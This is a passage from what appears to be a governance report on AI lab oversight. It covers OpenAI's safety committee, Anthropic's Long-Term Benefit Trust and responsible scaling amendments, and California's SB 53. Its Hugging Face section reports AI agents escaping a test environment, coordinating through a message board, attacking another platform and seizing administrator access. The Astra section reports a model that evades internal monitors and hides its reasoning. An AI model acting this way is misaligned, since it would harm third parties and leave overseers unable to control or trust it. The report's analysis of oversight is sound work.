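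Kolter was describing his own committee at a trial in which OpenAI was the defendant, so he had a reason to make it look effective. But he was under oath, and his account of the two requests could be checked against OpenAI's records. If the requests happened, the committee does not simply approve whatever it receives. The reference to a "final review" also suggests that the SSC reviews major models before release, which is more than the Preparedness Framework requires.

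The committee's requests for more data may be the better sign, because someone on it must have read the first set closely enough to see that something was missing. Management then waited until the members had what they wanted, whereas the directors in 2022 learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or over what concern. OpenAI released many models in the roughly twenty months between the committee's reform and the trial. Two formal delays could mean that the staff usually arrived well prepared, or that the committee seldom objected. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because management may respect the committee or may have found its requests easy to grant.

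### The Hugging Face incident: what staff knew and what the committee knew

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

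Not For Private Gain has assembled a chronology, largely from what OpenAI and its researchers have disclosed.

| Date (2026) | What happened and what staff knew | What the public knows about the SSC |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents began to communicate on an internal message board. A team noticed at some point in May but did not understand its significance. | Nothing |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation, and advised that stopping it "was not required". | Nothing |
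| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then patched. | Nothing |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. | Nothing |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the attack. It had taken a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face went public. | OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation |

The coalition concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. That seems harsh for May, since the people who saw the message board did not know what it was. It is easier to accept for July, because by then staff had linked strange behaviour to a specific test and seen a server go down, and OpenAI restarted its evaluations three days later.

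Telling the committee in June might not have helped. A fair briefing on 28 June would have included the responders' view that nothing needed to stop, so to stop anything, part-time directors would have had to overrule the people who had investigated. The decision on 7 July was simpler. A director with no technical background could have asked why it was safe to resume testing agents that had just crashed a server.

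Neither of OpenAI's frameworks requires anyone to put that question to the SSC. The committee can require reports, but only if it knows there is something to report. OpenAI's directors had the same difficulty with the India test in 2022. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions an internal plan to notify "appropriate internal teams" of an incident. The SSC may be one of those teams, but the published text does not name it.

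The committee may also have misunderstood OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI had often stressed the importance of monitoring the models it uses internally, but its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the evaluations in question. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs because it considered those the riskiest. Even if nobody lied, a director who had heard that OpenAI monitored its internal models could easily have assumed that this included models under test.

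Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. Investigators may find out what the SSC knew. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign group's scorecard from October 2026, California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI's incident. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

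### Astra and the safeguards OpenAI had not written

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The Preparedness Framework still contained no safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI was also still dealing with the Hugging Face incident, which had not involved Astra.

The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced stricter security for Astra and monitoring of all its uses as an agent. It also paused internal Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until OpenAI had the right safeguards. On 18 August, some training and testing was continuing under the stricter rules, but a significant number of jobs remained on hold. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted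 a large training run for future versions of the model. It declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

Until 1 September, OpenAI had found only that Astra might be Critical, and it slowed development without halting it. When it did find Astra to be Critical, it announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Because OpenAI announced both conclusions together, there was no period in which the framework's halt could apply.

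OpenAI can reasonably say that it respected the purpose of the rule. It held back a commercially important model, paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest run on hold for longer. But OpenAI also says in the Frontier Governance Framework that it treated earlier models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. The halt should have begun on 7 August under that practice, unless the controls OpenAI listed that day already amounted to the missing Critical standard.

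#### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's internal safeguards for Astra, which include encryption and tighter access for copies of the model, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop a job. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and OpenAI initially restricted that use before making the model more widely available to staff as a coding agent. For outside customers, OpenAI added monitoring for unauthorised behaviour and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

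These measures all apply to one model and its close relatives. The Preparedness Framework has an appendix of example safeguards for High capability, with ways to test whether they work. It has nothing comparable for Critical capability, so an approver could not compare Astra's safeguards with a standard OpenAI had set before it wanted to release the model. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising "at the moment of need".

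On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together. It published no revision before it released Astra, and none seems to have appeared since. The April 2025 text commits OpenAI to review the framework every year but only "potentially" to update it, so a review that changed nothing would meet the commitment. OpenAI has released its first Critical model under a framework that still describes such models as a future prospect.

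#### Who approved it

OpenAI has not said publicly who approved the release. Its announcements of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September do not mention the SSC, and the system card's account of internal deployment does not name an approver. Under the framework, the decision belonged to management. If the committee has the final say, as Сизов reports, it must have agreed by 3 September.

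Whoever made the decision had mixed evidence. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with the cyber safeguards switched off. Sol tried to access off-limits systems in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had become harder to monitor. It was less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. Monitoring was a large part of the case for releasing the model. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's section on the limits of its tests, adding that a lack of observed failures did not establish that Astra was reliable across settings.

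Better behaviour might well outweigh weaker monitoring, but a sensible person could have concluded the opposite, because good test results are weaker evidence if the model is better at hiding what it is doing. Ideally, an independent committee would make this judgment for itself. OpenAI has not said whether the SSC did so, accepted management's view or heard about it afterwards.

### Part-time directors, overlapping boards and Paul Christiano

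The SSC's members are part-time directors. The nonprofit has hired people for grant-making and general operations, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone there is dedicated to overseeing the corporation. As of September 2026, the nonprofit also had no chief executive of its own.

This argument relies on a lack of public information, and the committee may have more help than outsiders can see. When OpenAI formed it in 2024, the company said it would consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. It later promised the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams. But those teams work for the management the committee is supposed to check, and they have been through some upheaval. The head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI disputes a report, covered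 by Constantin, that it had disbanded the preparedness team that month. The agreements require the corporation to fund the nonprofit's oversight, so OpenAI could answer the criticism by publishing the committee's budget and headcount.

The nonprofit and the corporation also have nearly the same board. Of the nonprofit's 11 directors, all but Kolter and Paul Christiano also sit on the corporation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, to both boards. Directors who sit on both hear about the corporation's plans early, but they also help shape those plans and may not want to stop them. The SSC is probably better placed than the full board because, if its members from 2024 are still serving, two of the five sit only on the nonprofit's board.

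Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. As an OpenAI researcher, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, but warned that these estimates were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

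The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that his appointment was more of a public relations move than good governance. Even if so, he is still useful, because he and Kolter can spot flaws in an evaluation and have the technical depth that Toner and McCauley reportedly felt they lacked. But Christiano arrived six days after Astra's release, so if the committee made a decision about that release, which would be its biggest known decision, it did so before he joined.

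He asked the world to judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders trying to judge the SSC that way would have little evidence besides Kolter's testimony.

### The dismissed employees' letter

The committee depends on employees to tell it about problems, however expert its members are. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before wrote to the SSC, the SAG and the company's Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal at OpenAI.

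Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had worked on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. All three denied leaking information about a new and less monitorable model design to the press, and believed their contacts with outsiders had been part of their jobs. Wang said a failure by the IT department had left an executive's email in her inbox, and that she had opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

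The letter gives only one side of an employment dispute and doesn't settle whether OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. A company has legitimate reasons to control what its staff share with outsiders, especially during a security investigation. The three acknowledged that OpenAI was still developing its policies "in real time" when Korbak was dealing with METR. But their main worry could be justified even if the dismissals were fair. Employees who cannot tell what they are allowed to share will raise fewer concerns, and the committee would have no way of knowing what it had missed.

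Encouragingly, Balesni also said that he had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and had understood that senior people at OpenAI supported it. If so, at least some directors were talking directly to a safety researcher. The 2023 board mostly lacked such contact until Sutskever came forward.

The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors in the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI has started on the first request. In November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations were beginning work. That at least answers the employees' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to drop METR.

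### The first annual report

Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the corporation must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. It does not appear to have come out by early December.

The Not For Private Gain coalition had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC had exercised its authority, what resources it had, how it learned of safety incidents and what it did about them. The coalition also wanted confirmation that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. OpenAI could list in half a page the dates when the committee heard about the message board, the crashed server and the restarted evaluations. Those dates are not commercially sensitive, though some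 of the other information the coalition requested may be.

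## Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) regularly receive risk assessments and staff criticisms of them without asking, whereas OpenAI's committee has to ask for much of what it learns. Anthropic's board must also approve any change to the safety policy before it takes effect. But the assessments usually arrive after two executives have approved them, and Anthropic has published very little about how either body has used its powers.

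### Where the trust's power comes from

Anthropic, like OpenAI's for-profit arm, is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic points out that this legal form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders, and it set up the trust to address this.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which five trustees run to advance a stated purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors, and they get advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business.

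According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. It has no vote on other stockholder matters. Its influence over the safety policy is therefore mostly indirect. It advises on amendments and can replace directors who approve bad ones.

### What each body approves and receives

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the current rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) together propose changes to the policy. Amodei also sits on the board that considers their proposals.

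The same two executives normally approve each Risk Report before the board and the trust receive it.

| Matter | Board | LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the policy | Must approve | Gives advice |
| Risk Reports, every three to six months | Receives them after approval, with the internal feedback | Receives the same |
| Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Must approve | Must approve |
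| Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals | Receives it | Receives it |
| Briefings on training, test results and safeguards | None specified | Regular |
| Staff reports of possible breaches | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of a confirmed breach with a material safety risk | None specified |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | No stated right to request one | Can request one, public or private |
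| Choice of outside reviewers | Gives advice | Must approve |

The internal feedback may be the most useful item on this list. Anthropic asks its staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence in each draft, so a director with no technical training can at least see where the specialists disagreed.

Oddly, the board receives quarterly updates on suspected violations, but the trust, which can remove directors for ignoring them, has no stated right to those updates, though a director could pass them on. Staff can report a breach anonymously, and if the report concerns the RSO's own conduct, a board member must be among those who can receive it. This gives directors a source of information that does not depend on the officer in charge of the policy.

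Anthropic's board has less say over the tests than the policy originally intended. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That is a good practical reason, but the board now approves a description of a dangerous ability and leaves the staff to decide how to test for it.

### Reading a Risk Report

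Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what the directors and trustees have to judge. Its first part concerns misalignment, the danger that a model with wide access inside a company pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims over dozens of pages.

One of these claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through all its behaviour and is unknown to Anthropic. Four lines of evidence support this claim. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's alignment assessment of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

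Four moderately reassuring findings can be very reassuring together if they are reasonably independent of each other. They are much less so if a model that was good at hiding its goals would have made several of them unreliable at once. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A trustee who doesn't know how to run any of the tests could still ask how much that would weaken the combined case.

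The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which can hardly count as independent.

### The marginal-risk exception

Suppose a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, but several competitors already sell models that can do the same. Its absolute risk might be high, but its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what other developers already impose, might be small. Anthropic's policy allows the company to go ahead on this reasoning, with extra conditions.

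If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from the industry's models is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors. The report must explain how much that comparison affected the decision and what benefits would come from continuing. It must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The report needs approval from both the board and the trust only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision.

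The policy does not specify who decides whether the role is major. The RSO interprets the policy, and the RSO and the chief executive approve the reports, so in practice these two decide whether they need anyone else's approval. If they argue that the absolute risk is low, their own approval is enough, so even an honest executive might well present a borderline case that way. The board and the trust could object when they received the report, but by then the model might already be in use.

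There is no public sign that Anthropic has used the exception. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz notes approvingly that the August report covers both absolute and marginal risk, but a report can discuss marginal risk without relying on it.

Anthropic's February 2026 report shows why the choice of argument matters. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. That is a claim about absolute risk, so the exception would not apply. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim. The finding doesn't mean that the risk was high, but it does mean that two executives had approved an argument that outside specialists considered insufficient, under a rule that required no one else's consent.

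Anthropic has a better rule for a similar question elsewhere in the policy. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare, without the others' agreement, that a public Risk Report has too many important redactions. Anthropic could apply the same rule to the marginal-risk exception.

### Outside reviews that arrive late

Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions.

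A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic has revised that threshold twice since February. In July it specified that the threshold would not be met while the overall pace of progress was constant or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which is a defensible reading. But the edit also affects when Anthropic must bring in outsiders, and a director could easily approve it as a technical clarification without noticing that effect.

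The July version also guarantees access to an unredacted report to fewer employees, at least 200 rather than all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. It relies on these employees to speak up if the public report leaves out too much.

Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review whether or not these conditions hold. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither the people doing the work nor their supervisors can have close personal relationships with anyone there.

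The timing is weaker. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The directors and trustees may therefore finish their own review before reading anyone else's. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews completed first, and may require this later.

So far METR's reviews have taken more than 30 days. METR (2026) published its review of the February report on 8 May. Its review of part of the August report came out on 20 October, a month before Anthropic's stock market listing.

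*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's work on the August report as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. METR made minor changes in response to feedback and kept its conclusions. Under the policy's formal procedure, reviewers can publish whatever they like as long as they protect confidential information. METR expects different terms for its future reviews now that Anthropic has announced wider access for independent evaluators.

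METR's criticism of the February report seems to have had an effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. This is encouraging evidence that outside review can improve a Risk Report. But the review would have been more useful to the directors and trustees if they had received METR's objections with the original report.

#### The contractor conversations

The August report also disclosed a serious lapse. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for 11 months Anthropic had not screened contractors' exchanges with its models using its bioweapon classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result.

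Anthropic introduced these protections in May 2025 and disclosed the 11-month gap in August 2026, so the gap was almost certainly open in February 2026. If so, the board and the trust received a Risk Report that described the company's protections while they still had a large gap. Constantin's account does not establish whether anyone at Anthropic knew about the gap then. We also cannot infer from the number of conversations how many involved weapons, and contractors are less worrying than the general public.

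Anthropic found the problem and published it, as its policy requires. But the policy generally lets the company report such deviations in its next Risk Report, which may be up to six months away. The board would hear sooner if an employee reported the problem as a breach and Anthropic confirmed that it posed a material safety risk.

Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested an outside review of the August report, and says he would at least request one next time. METR reviewed the section on misalignment, and the trustees may have thought that was enough, but the contractor lapse concerned biological weapons.

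### Version 2.2: a footnote about insiders

Two amendments illustrate what the board's approval has meant. The first, version 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed only one footnote.

The footnote concerned AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Some of these protections guard against theft of a model's weights. The only insiders Anthropic had previously excluded from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," meaning very capable employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer had to stop a skilled employee acting alone.

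Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic explained the change by saying that the main weapons danger was many people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. For automated AI research, it was mostly worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which requires no theft.

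The first reason is plausible but incomplete, because if one employee stole and published the weights, many people would have a model without safeguards. In its current recommendations to the industry, Anthropic still treats stolen weights as a route to harm at the same weapons threshold. For automated research, it asks developers to guard even against malicious employees with the highest level of access.

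A director asked to approve version 2.2 would have wanted to know whether Anthropic could meet the old wording by 22 May. That would have determined whether the board was modestly correcting a standard that had been too broad or lowering one that the company was about to miss. The published reasons do not address this.

The board presumably approved the change after consulting the trust, as the policy requires for amendments. No public account describes what either body asked or advised. Anthropic publicly called the change "a minor revision". If staff described it to the board the same way, a busy director would have had little reason to ask about the timing.

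### Version 3.0: the end of the promise on absolute risk

The second amendment, Version 3.0 of February 2026, was far larger. It removed a promise about absolute risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep the commitment.

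The old promise was weaker than it sounded because it had an escape clause, which GovAI traces through the earlier versions of the policy. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then make a case to the US government for regulation.

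This clause was in a footnote, and many people outside the company took the commitment to be binding. The directors may or may not have read it that way. For a director who knew the footnote, version 3.0 mostly made an existing condition more prominent, but one who had relied on the opening sentence was giving up much more.

Along with the change to the headline promise, security that could stop the most capable governments from stealing a model became a recommendation to the industry in the new version. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explaining why, though GovAI suggests Anthropic may have decided these weapons were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe.

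#### A threshold that was getting hard to rule out

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic hesitantly concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of two thresholds for automated research. That threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

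Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with a single one at roughly the higher level and dropped the requirement for an affirmative case.

As with version 2.2, Anthropic relaxed a requirement when it was close to having to meet it. This change also has a reasonable defence. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the day of its determination, even though it did not think the policy required one, and the new Risk Reports cover some of the same ground. A board that approves changes to requirements needs to know how close the company is to triggering them.

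GovAI reports Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Anthropic was grading its own models, so this candid admission should have made directors more curious about the earlier findings of "not crossed".

#### What the board and the trust are known to have done

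Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who now chairs the board. Her brother Dario, as chief executive, had to propose the change. These ties make the views of the trustees, and of the directors the trust elected, especially important, though they don't show that the directors failed to scrutinise the change. Neither Anthropic nor the trust seems to have published those views.

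The trust gained new powers in April, when version 3.2 let it request outside reviews and veto the choice of reviewers, and formalised its regular briefings. The trustees may have asked for these powers after seeing how version 3.0 worked, or Anthropic may have offered them. Either way, someone had noticed that the trust needed more information than the February text guaranteed.

GovAI's view of version 3.0 was "rather negative" at first but became more positive. It thought Anthropic was better off being honest about its constraints than leaving in place a promise it would not keep. It also valued the Risk Reports, but warned that Anthropic still set its own goals and judged its own progress. GovAI suggested requiring board approval before Anthropic deployed models above a certain capability level, but version 3.4 does not include such a rule.

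Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Dario Amodei announced the pause to let safety and security measures keep up. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, so dropping the old commitment did not prevent a pause. But if the executives end this one early, the board can no longer hold them to a promise on absolute risk. It is not clear what part the board or the trust played in the decision.

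### How independent is the trust?

The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, as the company noted when it announced a new trustee in July (Anthropic, 2026). It also described the trustees as independent of management and investors, and the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Having no shares removes an obvious conflict of interest, especially in a company whose employees and founders have become very rich.

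The trust doesn't remove every conflict of interest. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He may have been an independent trustee, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company might hesitate to annoy the people who could offer it. A waiting period before such moves would help.

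After he left and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October, the trust had four trustees and one vacant seat. The other three trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of these four made a career in it. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September, was one of the trust's original members. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That seems fair, although Stubbs also advises the US government on defence and technology and can presumably follow a technical argument. Bernanke's experience is relevant to Anthropic's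 effects on the economy, which is why the company said it welcomed him, but it is less obviously relevant to judging whether a classifier works.

#### Who can overrule it

The older complaint is that the trust has too little power, or is too slow to use it. At one stage it had chosen only one director when it could have chosen three of five. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, said that directors elected by the trust still owed duties to stockholders, which would limit how far they could go against the company's commercial interests. But because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they must also consider the public.

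In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. The stock market listing has since changed how votes are distributed. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, which gives them control over the election of all directors except the trust's. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

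There is a case for letting someone overrule the trust, since the trustees choose their own successors and could make serious mistakes. It is more troubling that the founders are among those who can, because they include the chief executive, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its listing, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A day earlier, critics had published a statement about the risks the company was taking, which now has over 1,000 signatories. The founders' votes may protect Anthropic from outside investors who want it to spend less on safety, but they don't protect it if the founders themselves are wrong.

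Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. For now, its most useful power may be the right to call in an outside reviewer, which it can exercise without removing a director or winning a vote. But that right is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy.

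## California: a framework is published but not approved

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. A developer that breaks its own framework may therefore be breaking state law. But no state official approves the framework's content at any stage, so California can enforce a developer's promises but cannot decide how demanding they are.

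### What the law requires

The full text of the law is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. SB 53 requires "large frontier developers" to have a framework. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but they don't need a framework. Because the threshold depends on the computing used to train a model and not on what the model can do, the law would not cover a dangerous model that took less computing to train.

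The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. They include:

- its capability thresholds, and how it tests for them
- the safeguards that follow from the results
- how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company
- its use of outside evaluators
- the security of unreleased weights
- risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight
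- the governance practices that make sure staff carry all this out.

SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to ten subjects, but it does not set a maximum for any threshold or a minimum for any safeguard. It also does not require the company's board to approve the text. A company could presumably comply with a very lax framework, as long as the framework covered all ten subjects and the company followed it.

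The law sends different information to different people, and few of them have to do anything with it.

| Information | Who receives it | When | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, and any material change with a justification | The public | Changes within 30 days | Nothing |
| Summaries of the risk assessments for a new model | The public | By the time of release | Nothing |
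| Summaries of risk assessments of internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses | Keep them secure |
| Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | Review them, and report anonymised totals each year from 2027 |
| Employees' anonymous internal warnings, and the company's response | The company's officers and directors | At least once a quarter | Nothing specified |

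If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

A company that fails to publish, fails to report, makes a materially false statement about its compliance or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. Even for the smallest company that must have a framework, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

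### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of one trigger

The first public dispute over whether a company had broken its framework came five weeks after the law took effect. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the rating called for.

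The missing safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model rated High in cybersecurity. In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI said they were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

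Whether OpenAI violated its framework depends almost entirely on which reading is used. Under the Midas Project's reading, a High rating was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI had already given the model that rating, so releasing it without them would have been a violation. OpenAI's reading also requires the model to have long-range autonomy. OpenAI judged that it did not, so under this reading no extra safeguards were due and there was no violation.

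The Midas Project also disputed the judgment on autonomy, because OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks without help. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the opinion of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

OpenAI handled its doubts about the two conditions differently. It wrote in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached the High threshold, but applied the rating anyway as a precaution. It did not take the same precaution over autonomy. If it had, the safeguards would have been due under its own reading. The experts may have been much surer about autonomy than about hacking, but an outsider can't check that.

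Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Even if it was, the Midas Project reasonably replies that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. A safety report is also an odd place to clarify it. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify a material change to its framework, and a company can avoid that step by calling the change a clarification.

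OpenAI's good faith might not have protected it in court. The law excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but makes no such exception for breaking the framework itself. A judge who preferred the Midas Project's reading could therefore have excused what OpenAI said about its compliance and still penalised the company for the release.

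No judge seems to have considered the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No action over this model appears to have become public since. OpenAI has also designated its newer Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, so a ruling on the old framework's wording might have little effect on its future releases.

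### What California finds out

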